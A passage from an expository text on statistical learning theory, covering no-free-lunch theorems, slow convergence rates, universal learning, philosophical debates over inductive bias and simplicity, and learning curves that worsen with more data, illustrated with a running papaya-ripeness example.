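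*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives the textbook's proof in Isabelle, a computer program that checked each logical step.

### How bad the worst task can be

The figures 1/8 and 1/7 may look mild, but they come from choosing only 2n inputs. If X has at least kn inputs, for a whole number k of 2 or more, the same argument works with kn of them. The sample then covers at most a fraction 1/k of the inputs, and the learner's average error on the rest is 1/2. The expected risk on the worst task is therefore at least

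1/2 − 1/(2k).

This version is an exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book. Suppose the shopper answers 20 yes-or-no questions about each papaya. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, more than ten times a sample of 100,000, so we can take k = 10. The worst task then has an expected risk of at least 0.45, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin. With 60 questions there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of answers, and the expected risk on the worst task is about 0.4999996 even with a sample of a trillion papayas.

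The bound counts the sample as if no input appeared twice. A formula in *No free lunch theorems*, a set of online notes, takes repeats into account. If K inputs are equally likely, a fresh input differs from all n examples with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, so the worst task has an expected risk of at least

½ (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

| Yes-or-no features | Possible inputs K | Examples n | Expected risk on the worst task, at least |
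| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100,000 | 0.4545 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.1 million | 0.01 |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 1 trillion | 0.4999996 |

When the K inputs are equally likely, a learner that memorises its training data and labels unseen inputs by coin toss has exactly this expected risk for every labelling. So if nothing restricts the labels, no learner can guarantee a lower expected risk on such inputs.

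Real inputs are seldom spread so evenly. Most combinations of 60 answers probably don't describe any real papaya. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, extend the theorem to uneven distributions. They measure unevenness by the Rényi entropy, whose exponential is an effective number of distinct examples. It equals K when K examples are equally likely, and 1 when the same example always appears. They prove that successful learning requires an amount of data on the order of this exponential. They also prove that once the data are plentiful relative to the entropy, training error stays close to risk for any learner that ignores the order of its examples, however large its hypothesis class.

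This second result is most useful when examples recur. Two photographs are practically never identical, so the effective number of photographs is larger than any data set. Because a learner cannot have seen most new photographs before, it can classify them well only if it has a bias that suits photographs.

### No sample size for the class of all functions

The theorem implies that the class H of all functions from an infinite set X to the labels 0 and 1 has infinite sample complexity. Suppose H were PAC learnable. Then for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 there would be a learner and a number n such that n examples give a risk of at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.9, on every task that some function labels perfectly. Since X is infinite, it has more than 2n inputs, so by the no-free-lunch theorem there is such a task on which this learner has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.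 Both 1/8 and 1/7 are more than 0.1, so n examples are not enough. The same argument applies to every n, so H is not PAC learnable.

If X is finite, the class of all functions has a finite sample complexity, but it is of little use. With 20 yes-or-no features, the class has 2^(1,048,576) members, and the bound for finite classes gives about 73 million examples at ε = δ = 0.01. With 60 features, the bound gives about 8 × 10¹⁹. Both figures exceed the number of possible inputs, so a learner with that many examples could look up most answers.

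Step 2 of the proof needs only classifiers that label the chosen 2n inputs in every possible way, so the worst f can come from any class that shatters them. The same idea gives the lower bound of (V − 1)/(32ε) examples from the previous section. Sutherland's version takes V points that H shatters and gives one of them nearly all the probability. The other V − 1 points share a probability of (V − 1)/(4n). A sample of n examples then usually contains fewer than half of these rare points, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to them alone. With probability at least 1/7, the learner's risk on the rare points is at least 1/8, so its overall risk is at least (V − 1)/(32n).

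Linear classifiers on 10,000 features have a VC dimension V of 10,001. The 10,000 rare points have a total probability of 0.08, so only about 2,500 of 31,250 examples fall on them. A risk of 1/8 on those points adds 0.01 to the total risk. For every labelling of the 10,001 points, some hyperplane separates the two classes, but for some labellings the margin is at most about a hundredth of the radius of the data.

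### Which comes first, the task or the sample size

In the proof, we fix the learner and the sample size n before choosing the task's 2n inputs and their labels. If we choose the task first and let n depend on it, even the memoriser can succeed.

To see this, suppose that the kinds of papaya form a finite or infinite list 1, 2, 3, ..., and that each kind is either always ripe or never ripe. In any one task, some finite number of kinds makes up at least 99% of the fruit. A large enough sample will almost certainly include all of these, and the memoriser's risk is then at most 1%. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that the memoriser also works with noisy labels if it predicts the majority label among the stored examples of the same kind. Its risk then tends to the Bayes error on every task over a countable set of inputs, which means that it is universally consistent.

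On a continuous scale of colour and softness, no papaya exactly matches a stored one, so the memoriser gains nothing from more data. The learner has to use the labels of nearby papayas instead. *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1977) showed that a vote among the k nearest neighbours is universally consistent if k grows with the number of examples n while k/n shrinks to zero.

A growing k averages out the noise in the labels, and a shrinking k/n keeps the neighbours close to the fresh papaya. With k = √n, the shopper consults 100 neighbours in a sample of 10,000 (1%) and 1,000 neighbours in a sample of a million (0.1%). If 60% of the papayas with certain measurements are ripe, a majority vote among 100 of them comes out "unripe" about 2% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 practically never does.

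Stone's theorem, surprisingly, makes no assumption about how smoothly ripeness varies. Its proof relies partly on the geometrical fact that, in the square of colour and softness, a papaya can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. A small set of misleading papayas therefore cannot spoil the predictions everywhere. In higher dimensions the limit is a larger constant that does not depend on n.

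Written out in full, the results differ in the order in which the learner, the sample size and the task enter.

| Statement | Order of choices | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sample size for all tasks (false) | There is a learner such that for every ε there is an n such that for every task | the expected risk is at most L* + ε |
| No-free-lunch theorem (true) | For every learner and every n there is a task with L* = 0 | the expected risk is at least 1/4 |
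| Universal consistency (true) | There is a learner such that for every task and every ε there is an n₀ such that for every n ≥ n₀ | the expected risk is at most L* + ε |

The no-free-lunch theorem contradicts the first row when ε is below 1/4. It is compatible with universal consistency, which allows n₀ to depend on the task. Both hold for the nearest-neighbour rule on the banded papayas of the previous section.

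Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that consistency is a good reason to choose a learner. Memorising is consistent on countable inputs, which already suggests that the requirement is weak. They also show how to make almost any learner with a guarantee consistent on such inputs. The modified learner runs the original, computes a bound on its risk, and memorises instead if the bound is too large. It behaves exactly like the original whenever the original did well, so consistency is a poor guide to a learner's performance at practical sample sizes.

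### Arbitrarily slow learning

A universally consistent learner's risk approaches the Bayes error on every task as the sample size n grows. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that no rate of convergence holds for every task. For any learner, any Bayes error L* between 0 and 1/2, and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a single task with Bayes error L*, the same for every n, on which the learner's error exceeds L* + aₙ for infinitely many n.

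This can happen with a countable list of kinds of papaya, sorted into groups. The first group has 10⁴ kinds and a total probability of 1/2, the second has 10¹⁶ kinds and a total probability of 1/4, the third has 10⁶⁴ kinds and a total probability of 1/8, and so on. Within a group, all kinds are equally common, and a separate coin toss has permanently determined whether each kind is ripe.

After 100,000 papayas the shopper has seen practically every kind in the first group and practically none in the others. The unseen kinds make up half the fruit, and she can only guess their labels, so her expected risk is about 1/4. Buying more barely helps until the sample approaches 10¹⁶ papayas. Her risk then falls to 1/8, where it stays until about 10⁶⁴. The memoriser's risk tends to zero on this task, as universal consistency requires, but larger groups could make it fall arbitrarily slowly.

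Devroye's result requires a single labelling that is bad at infinitely many sample sizes n, and averaging over coin-toss labels again shows that one exists. Suppose that under every labelling, the share of unseen fruit that the learner mislabels eventually dropped to a quarter or less and stayed there. Its average over all labellings would then also end up at a quarter or less. But with coin-toss labels the average is one half at every n, so under some labelling the share exceeds a quarter at infinitely many n.

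Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, note that the bad task changes with n in worst-case bounds such as the no-free-lunch theorem, but stays the same in Devroye's theorem. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, conclude that no learner reaches the Bayes error at a specified rate on all tasks. A stronger result holds when the Bayes error is zero. For any learner and any sequence aₙ that starts at 1/16 or less, never rises and tends to zero, there is a task on which the learner's expected risk is at least aₙ at every n, not just at infinitely many.

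Assumptions that sound strong do not always help. Slow rates remain possible when the inputs are spread evenly over an interval and the probability of ripeness varies infinitely smoothly along it, because a smooth curve can have any number of wiggles. They also remain possible when papayas have two measurements and the ripe region is convex, because a convex shape can contain any subset of points on a circle and exclude the rest. To get a rate, the shopper has to assume something that limits the number of wiggles or corners.

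### Three possible speeds

Someone who does assume a hypothesis class can ask how fast the risk falls on each task separately, without requiring one bound for all of them. The worst-case theory doesn't determine this rate because, as Antos and Lugosi pointed out in 1998, the task with the largest error may change with the sample size. The lower bounds of the previous section therefore leave open whether the error falls exponentially on every task.

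The gap between the two questions is already visible in a class with two classifiers. One of them labels every papaya unripe, and the other labels exactly the spotted papayas ripe. A learner that predicts "unripe" until it meets a ripe spotted papaya errs only if the second classifier is the true one and the sample contains no spotted fruit. If a share s of the papayas have spots, its expected risk is then

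s(1 − s)ⁿ.

For s = 0.1 the risk is about 0.000003 after 100 papayas, and it falls by a tenth with every further papaya. After the same 100 papayas, a task with s = 0.01 has a risk of 0.0037. For each n the risk is highest at s = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(2.7n). So the risk falls exponentially on every fixed task, but the worst case over tasks, which PAC theory describes, falls only like 1/n.

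Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, built a general theory of the first kind of speed. They treat the realizable case and say that a class is learnable at rate R if there is a learner such that, for every realizable task, there are constants C and c with

expected risk ≤ C · R(cn) for all n.

A universal rate differs from a uniform guarantee only in that its constants may depend on the task. "A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that for any class with at least three classifiers, the best possible rate is e^(−n), 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. No class has a best rate between these, such as 1/n² or 1/√n.

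Which rate applies depends on a game between a questioner and an opponent. The questioner names an input, the opponent gives it either label, and the questioner chooses the next input after seeing that label. The class has an infinite Littlestone tree if the questioner can keep choosing inputs forever so that, whatever labels the opponent gives, some classifier in the class agrees with all the labels so far.

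Thresholds on a continuous scale of softness have such a tree. The questioner starts at 0.5. If the answer is "ripe", the threshold is at or below 0.5 and the next question is 0.25. If the answer is "unripe", the next question is 0.75. The questioner can continue this way forever. Thresholds on whole-number grades 1, 2, 3 and so on have no such tree, although there are infinitely many of them. Once the opponent calls some grade ripe, say grade 7, at most seven thresholds remain and the questioner soon runs out of questions.

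An infinite tree also shows where the rate 1/n comes from. Suppose the first question has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and coin tosses determine the answers. After n examples, the questions that the sample has not reached typically have a total probability of about 1/n. The learner can only guess the answer to the first of these, so its risk is also of order 1/n.

The questioner needs a stronger position to force an arbitrarily slow rate. It names one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and the opponent may label each batch in any way. If the questioner can continue forever, the class has what Bousquet and colleagues call an infinite VCL tree, after Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone, and no rate holds on every task. The class of all functions on an infinite set has such a tree.

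The VC dimension does not determine which of these trees a class has. Suppose papayas come in crates, and crate number k holds k different kinds. All the ripe kinds come from a single crate, but the shopper does not know which crate or which kinds in it are ripe. The class shatters every crate, so its VC dimension is infinite and it has no finite sample complexity. Yet it is learnable at an exponential rate, because once the shopper finds a ripe papaya, the crate is known and only finitely many classifiers remain.

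Suppose all the papayas come from one crate, which holds k equally common kinds, all ripe. After seeing n papayas, a learner that predicts "unripe" for any kind it has not seen has an expected risk of (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. With 1,000 papayas, this is about 0.00004 for 100 kinds and 0.999 for a million kinds. The risk falls exponentially with n for any given crate, but no single n is enough for all crates.

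ERM can fail here, even though it is enough for PAC learning whenever PAC learning is possible. Bousquet and colleagues give examples of classes that are learnable at an exponential rate but on which some ERM learners are arbitrarily slow. Their learners use a winning strategy for the opponent in the question game, run it on several batches of the data, and combine the resulting classifiers.

In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) drop the assumption that some classifier in the class is perfect and measure the excess risk over the best classifier in the class. The same two trees determine the rate, but there are four possible rates instead of three.

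| Hypothesis class | Example | Rate when some classifier is perfect | Rate of the excess risk on any task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite | A million rules | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | Thresholds on whole-number grades | e^(−n) | as close to exponential as one likes, but not quite exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | Thresholds on a continuous scale | 1/n | faster than 1/√n on every task, but with no fixed faster rate |
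| Infinite VCL tree | All functions on an infinite set | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

In the agnostic setting, the worst-case theory has only two outcomes, a rate of 1/√n if the VC dimension is finite and no convergence if it is infinite. In the third row of the table, the improvement on 1/√n may be tiny, because for any learner and any specific rate faster than 1/√n, there is a task on which the learner does not achieve that rate.

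### Measuring the risk afterwards

The shopper can't use any of these rates to work out how many papayas to buy, because the constants C and c depend on the task, which she does not know. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that consistency has the same weakness, because when a consistent learner does badly, its user can't tell how much more data it needs.

She can, however, measure how well she has done. If she sets aside 10,000 randomly chosen papayas that were not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the error on them is within 0.017 of the true risk with probability 99%. This holds for every task, including the worst tasks of the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem limits what can be guaranteed before she sees any data, but she can still detect a bad task by testing on the papayas she set aside.

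A learner cannot measure how much better she might have done. For any sample size and any method of estimating the Bayes error, the lowest risk any rule can achieve, there is a task on which the estimate is wrong by nearly 1/4 on average. Suppose there are so many kinds of papaya that no two in the sample are of the same kind. In one task, a separate coin toss decides whether each individual papaya is ripe, so the Bayes error is 1/2. In another, a single coin toss decides for all papayas of a kind, so the Bayes error is 0. Both tasks produce samples that look the same, a list of different kinds with random labels, so any estimate close to one Bayes error is far from the other. A measured risk of 0.45 may therefore be due to noise that no learner can remove, or to this learner's failure to find a perfect rule.

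## Averaged over all tasks, are all learners equal?

The theorem in the previous section shows that every learner does badly on some task. An older group of results shows that, averaged over all tasks, every learner does equally well on inputs it has not seen. David Wolpert published a first version in 1992, Cullen Schaffer followed in 1994 with a "conservation law for generalization performance", and Wolpert published a longer treatment in 1996. Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) dispute this reading in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*.

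In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation. These compare methods that search for a function's highest or lowest value by trying one point after another, not methods that learn to predict from labelled examples.

### Three days of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald introduce the idea with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the day's bowl will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls tasted. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A predictor needs an answer for seven situations: the first morning, the two possible records after one day, and the four possible records after two. So there are 2⁷ = 128 possible predictors.

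Two of the learners, the copier and the contrarian, predict T on the first day. After that, the copier predicts the previous day's result and the contrarian predicts the opposite.

| History | Copier's error | Contrarian's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | 0 | 2/3 |
| TTN | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TNT | 2/3 | 0 |
| TNN | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| NTT | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NTN | 1 | 1/3 |
| NNT | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NNN | 1/3 | 1 |

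All 128 predictors, including these two, have an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. Once we know a predictor's rule, we can reconstruct the history from a list of the days on which it was right and wrong, so the eight histories match the eight possible lists one to one. One list has no mistakes, three have one, three have two, and one has three. If all eight histories are equally likely, every predictor therefore has an expected error of 1/2, whether it learns from the past, predicts the opposite of what the past suggests, or ignores it.

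### Off-training-set risk

Wolpert and Schaffer proved the corresponding result for classifiers. Suppose that the possible inputs form a finite or countable list, and that each input x has its own probability p(x) of having the label 1. To average over tasks, draw every p(x) independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Then, for every learner and every distribution of inputs, as long as the sample leaves some inputs unseen,

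average off-training-set risk = 1/2.

The off-training-set risk is the probability of mislabelling a new example whose input is not in the training set. As with the coin-toss labels in the worst-case proof, when we average over all tasks, the training set gives no information about the label of an unseen x, so either prediction is wrong half the time.

Ordinary risk also counts inputs the learner has already seen, and learners differ on these inputs even under the uniform average. Suppose the shopper has cut open one papaya of a certain kind and found it ripe. Since p(x) was uniform beforehand, the next papaya of that kind is ripe with probability 2/3. A learner that predicts the stored label has an average error of 1/3 on that kind, compared with 2/3 for a learner that predicts the opposite.

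Wolpert considers off-training-set risk a more natural measure of generalisation than ordinary risk. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not convinced, because when labels are noisy, a learner can still learn more about inputs it has already seen. In practice, the choice between the two measures often matters little. They cite a 2006 result by Teemu Roos and colleagues, which shows that if all combinations of m yes-or-no features are equally common, the two expected risks differ by at most n/2ᵐ, where n is the number of training examples. With 40 features and a million examples, the difference is less than one in a million.

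### The argument for equal justification

The step from the theorem to Wolpert's conclusion needs further premises, which can be set out like this:

1. Averaged uniformly over tasks, every learner has an off-training-set risk of 1/2.
2. Someone who assumes nothing about the task has no reason to give one task more weight than another, so the uniform average is the right basis for comparing learners.
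3. To justify preferring one learner to another, one must show that it has a lower expected error on this basis.
4. Therefore nobody can justify preferring any learner to any other without making assumptions about the task.

The conclusion applies even to some absurd learners. Cross-validation trains several learners on part of the data and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the rest, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most. According to the argument, both are equally well justified, and so are ERM and "anti-ERM", which picks the classifier with the highest training error.

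Wolpert accepts that real tasks are not uniformly distributed and that some learners therefore tend to do better in practice. His claim is about what anyone can prove beforehand, and he puts the burden of proof on the user who prefers a particular learner.

### What the uniform average assumes

Premise 1 is a theorem, and the most common objection is to premise 2. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that averaging uniformly over labels amounts to assuming "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Unsurprisingly, all learners are equal in such a world.

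Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that on every task, ERM's expected risk is at most √(ln|H|/(2n)) above the risk of the best classifier in H, and anti-ERM's expected risk is at most the same amount below the risk of the worst. With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, this amount is 0.026. If the best classifier has a risk of 0.2 and the worst a risk of 0.8, ERM's expected risk is at most 0.226 and anti-ERM's is at least 0.774.

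Both methods can still average 1/2 over all tasks because, under the uniform average, the class almost never contains a classifier noticeably better than guessing. Take 40 yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally common. The risk of a fixed classifier is an average of about 10¹² independent draws, and it typically lies within 0.0000003 of one half. Even the best and worst of the million classifiers are almost certain to be within 0.000002 of one half.

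Defenders of the equivalence claim reply that the result doesn't need exactly uniform weights, since Rao's group and Wolpert both extended it to other weightings. But those weightings must keep a certain symmetry, so the same complaint applies to them.

Wolpert's stronger reply is that learner A beats learner B under just as many weightings of tasks as B beats A, so the two tie again when we average over weightings. The uniform distribution is then the average case rather than an exception. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that an even average over weightings needs justification as much as an even average over tasks does.

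They also ask what the probability of a task could mean. If it is a degree of belief, the uniform distribution is just one option, and philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that ignorance requires it. If it is a physical chance, some process would have to generate tasks at random. Wolpert suggests that someone who knew enough physics and human psychology could calculate the chances, but that is no reason to expect them to be uniform.

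I think premise 2 fails because it treats a strong assumption about tasks as no assumption. The worst-case theorem of the previous section still holds, because it doesn't average over tasks.

### Learners that need a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald mainly object to the idea of a learner in premise 3. In the theorems, a learner is a function that takes only data. But ERM also needs a hypothesis class, Bayesian learning needs a prior, which is a set of weights on the possible rules, and cross-validation needs a list of candidate learners. In each case, the user supplies a model as a second input, and the inductive bias comes from that model.

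ERM makes good use of whatever model it is given, since its expected risk is close to that of the best classifier in that model on every task. So does a simple form of cross-validation that trains m learners on half of n examples and picks the one with the fewest errors on the other half. Its expected risk is at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best of the m learners trained on half the data. For 1,000 learners and 20,000 examples, the bound is 0.019.

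Anti-ERM has no comparable guarantee. It can beat ERM on particular tasks, but by the two bounds above, with a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, it can have a lower expected risk than ERM only if the best and worst classifiers in the class differ in risk by less than 0.053.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that ERM has a bias of its own, since it assumes that the sample is not misleading. But they argue that this assumption is already part of the problem, which states that the examples are independent draws from the task. The vaccination surveys show what happens when the examples are not independent draws.

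A more serious limitation is that a justification relative to a model doesn't justify the model. The shopper's choice of rectangles assumes that papayas resemble other fruit, and that assumption also needs justifying. David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century when he argued that logic cannot prove that unseen cases will resemble seen ones, and that an appeal to past success already assumes they will.

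Some philosophers think that Hume made a mistake about quantifiers. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it does not follow that every inference needs the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The shopper, for example, only needs a belief about fruit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this local view closer to how people actually investigate things, but they concede that it doesn't end the regress. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems leave Hume's problem no worse than it was.

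The separation between method and model also does not work for every learner. It is unclear what the model of a nearest-neighbour rule would be. A large neural network can represent practically any continuous function, so its hypothesis class excludes almost nothing. Its useful bias comes from the interaction between the network and the training procedure, and the user does not specify it as an input. We still need to know why this bias suits the tasks that people give neural networks.

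### Do real tasks share a structure?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data sets have a common structure and that neural networks favour it. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string in a fixed programming language. Almost all strings are nearly incompressible, since at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of the strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits. If the labels of 10,000 papayas were drawn uniformly at random, the chance that the resulting 10,000-bit string could be shortened by even 100 bits would be less than 2 × 10⁻³⁰.

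Labels that a learner can predict are compressible. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to one label for each papaya and is correct for about 90% of them. A standard code can then store the labels in about 0.47 bits each, or 4,690 bits for 10,000 papayas. If the classifier takes up less than about 5,300 bits, storing both takes less space than storing the raw labels. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several tables of data and two collections of small photographs, and the labels of most of the data sets shrank well below their raw size. Real labels are therefore very unlike typical labels drawn uniformly at random.

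To test whether networks favour simple structure in general, researchers trained networks designed for images on tables about subjects such as airline delays, presenting each column as a pixel. The networks predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A bound based on the compressed size of each network accounted for most of this performance.

They also tested language models. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Randomly initialised copies of the earlier GPT-2 produced repetitive sequences of ten symbols far more often than irregular ones. These copies had not been trained on any data, so this tendency must come from the network's design and the way its initial weights are drawn.

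Goldblum and colleagues also argue that choosing a suitable model doesn't require a human expert. They give the example of comparing 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples, and say the gap between validation error and risk would be below 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability. The bound they use gives about 2.4 percentage points.

It is unclear how general the shared structure is. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Damien Teney and others, who argue that the simplicity bias of standard networks suits image classification but is inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tables. They also suggest that some of the simplicity in data sets may come from the people who collect, sort and standardise them. The evidence is about existing data sets, so expecting the next one to resemble them is another inference from experience.

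### No free lunch for learning from past tasks

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland, September 2026) presses this objection. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success can't be the ultimate reason to expect simplicity, though they don't deny that real data are simple. They support the argument with a no-free-lunch theorem for meta-learning, which means learning from earlier tasks what to expect of later ones.

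Let each task be a function that assigns one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs. There are 19¹⁹, or about 2 × 10²⁴, such functions. Suppose a learner has seen a thousand tasks, all of them straight lines. The list of tasks is itself a function from task numbers to tasks. Among all lists that begin with those thousand lines, each of the 19¹⁹ functions appears in position 1,001 equally often. The learner can use past tasks to predict the next one only if it already expects lists of tasks to be regular.

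The same argument applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one of the 2 × 10²⁴ functions. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that give the right output survive. After three days, all survivors have given three right answers. But if every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day, the same as if they were guessing. Real evolution did better, they suggest, because molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones, so the starting population was not uniform.

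This argument also counts all functions equally, but it doesn't need premise 2. Wolpert's conclusion depends on the uniform average being the right one. Here the counting only shows that the data are logically compatible with every continuation, so some bias must come from outside the data.

### A straight line against a cubic

The same paper has a small example that shows how hard it is to say which bias is right. The arithmetic is modulo 19, meaning that only the remainder after division by 19 counts, so 26 is the same as 7. A learner sees f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). The natural guess is f₁(x) = x, but the cubic

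f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits just as well, because the product is zero at all three points.

| x | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁(x) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| f₂(x) | 9 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

The two functions disagree on all 16 unseen inputs. Restricting the learner to polynomials of degree 3 or less leaves 19⁴ = 130,321 functions. Of these, 19 fit the data, and each gives a different value for f(0).

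The advice from learning theory is to use a smaller class. There are 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀, of which only f₁ fits, and 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, of which only f₂ fits. The bound for finite classes depends only on size, so it is the same for both. If the truth is f₁, every function in the cubic class is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs, and if the truth is f₂, every straight line is wrong on at least 16.

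The guarantees do not cover a class constructed after looking at the data, as Sterkenburg points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2026), and the cubic class was constructed that way. Choosing straight lines in advance risks failing to fit the data, since three random outputs would lie on a line only one time in 19. But someone who happened to choose the cubic class in advance would have taken the same risk and earned the same guarantee, and the theory doesn't determine which class to choose.

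### Short programs and the choice of language

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that f₂ was not available beforehand. A short program can choose f₁ after seeing only f(4) = 4. To choose f₂ before seeing all three examples, a program would need to contain about as much information as the examples. They therefore recommend a bias towards what is *accessible*, meaning whatever a short program can produce from the information the learner already has. For a computer, this information might include its installed software and the web. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but it is accessible to anyone with a link to it.

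The formal version builds on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible program as a predictor, gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and predicts with the weighted mixture. Under log loss, a predictor that gave probability q to what happened loses log₂(1/q) bits. Because the mixture gives every sequence at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that a program of length ℓ gives it, the mixture's total loss is at most ℓ bits more than the program's, however long the sequence is.

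Suppose that the later values in the example do follow f₂. Singling out one of 130,321 cubics takes 17 bits, and a blind guess among 19 outputs loses 4.25 bits. A mixture that includes all the cubics therefore loses about four blind guesses' worth of bits more than a rival that used f₂ from the start, plus the bits needed to specify that the function is a cubic. After that, the gap stops growing. Ebtekar and colleagues prove more generally that the mixture can lose to a rival only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the learner did not have.

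Their result has limits, most of which they state themselves. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so it is an ideal and not a usable method. The bound also omits a constant that depends on the reference computer. Three examples from the mod-19 task together contain less than 13 bits, so the constant could easily matter more than the data when predicting f(0). The guarantee is also only comparative, so if the world followed no accessible pattern, the mixture would predict badly, and so would every other predictor.

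Philosophers of statistical learning had already raised the main difficulty with preferring short programs. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no individual function is simple in itself, because the length of its description depends on the language. In a language with a one-letter name for f₂ and none for f₁, the straight line is written as "f₂(x) minus (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)", so the cubic is the simpler function.

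Ebtekar and colleagues accept this. Any probability distribution can be read as a preference for short descriptions in some language, and even Solomonoff's weights can be made to favour arbitrary sequences of a given length. They therefore replace simplicity with accessibility: a learner uses the languages it already has rather than choosing one freely, and a learner with languages like ours can describe f₁ more briefly than f₂.

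I think this determines which language a given learner should use, but it doesn't explain why the world should be predictable in that language. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's terms, the available information is a second input, and the guarantee is relative to that information.

Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity that doesn't depend on ranking individual functions. The user arranges hypothesis classes in a sequence before seeing the data, and the learner accepts a class with a larger VC dimension only if it fits sufficiently better. The guarantee holds whether or not the truth is simple, so the preference is a sensible strategy and not a belief about the world. But the user still has to choose the sequence. Someone who put the cubic class before the straight lines would have an equally valid guarantee but learn more slowly if the truth were f₁.

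## Learning curves that get worse with more data

For several standard learners, extra examples increase the risk on some tasks, even when every example is drawn independently from the task and the risk is averaged over all possible samples. Sampling bias, which spoiled the vaccination surveys, plays no part in these cases.

### What the curve measures

The learning curve of a learner A on a task D plots the expected risk

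E[L(A(S))], where S is a random sample of n examples from D,

against n. The average matters because a single run can get worse through bad luck alone. A learning curve is monotone if it never rises, which requires only that an extra example does not hurt on average.

Many researchers take it for granted that more data means better learning. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) lists textbooks and papers that do, including Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book, which states that the curve must start to fall once the sample size exceeds the VC dimension. But the theorems in that book are upper bounds, and the risk can rise while its bound falls. For example, ERM over a million classifiers has an expected excess risk of at most 0.026 with 10,000 examples and at most 0.013 with 40,000. An increase from 0.001 to 0.010 would satisfy both bounds.

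### Peaking

Suppose we want to predict a papaya's sweetness, a number, from p = 100 laboratory measurements of the fruit. The measurements are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Sweetness is a weighted sum of them plus noise with a variance of 1, and the squares of the true weights add up to 1. Always predicting zero then gives an excess risk of 1, measured as squared error beyond the unavoidable noise.

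The learner is ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on the sample. With fewer than 100 examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the sample perfectly, and the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact risk of this learner. For the sweetness task, the excess risk is

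(1 − n/p) + n/(p − n − 1) when n ≤ p − 2,

p/(n − p − 1) when n ≥ p + 2,

and infinite when n is 99, 100 or 101.

| Examples n | Excess risk of least squares | Excess risk with a penalty on large weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite | 0.62 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Increasing the sample from 50 to 90 examples multiplies the excess risk of least squares by almost seven. With 201 or fewer papayas, the shopper would do at least as well by ignoring the data and predicting zero.

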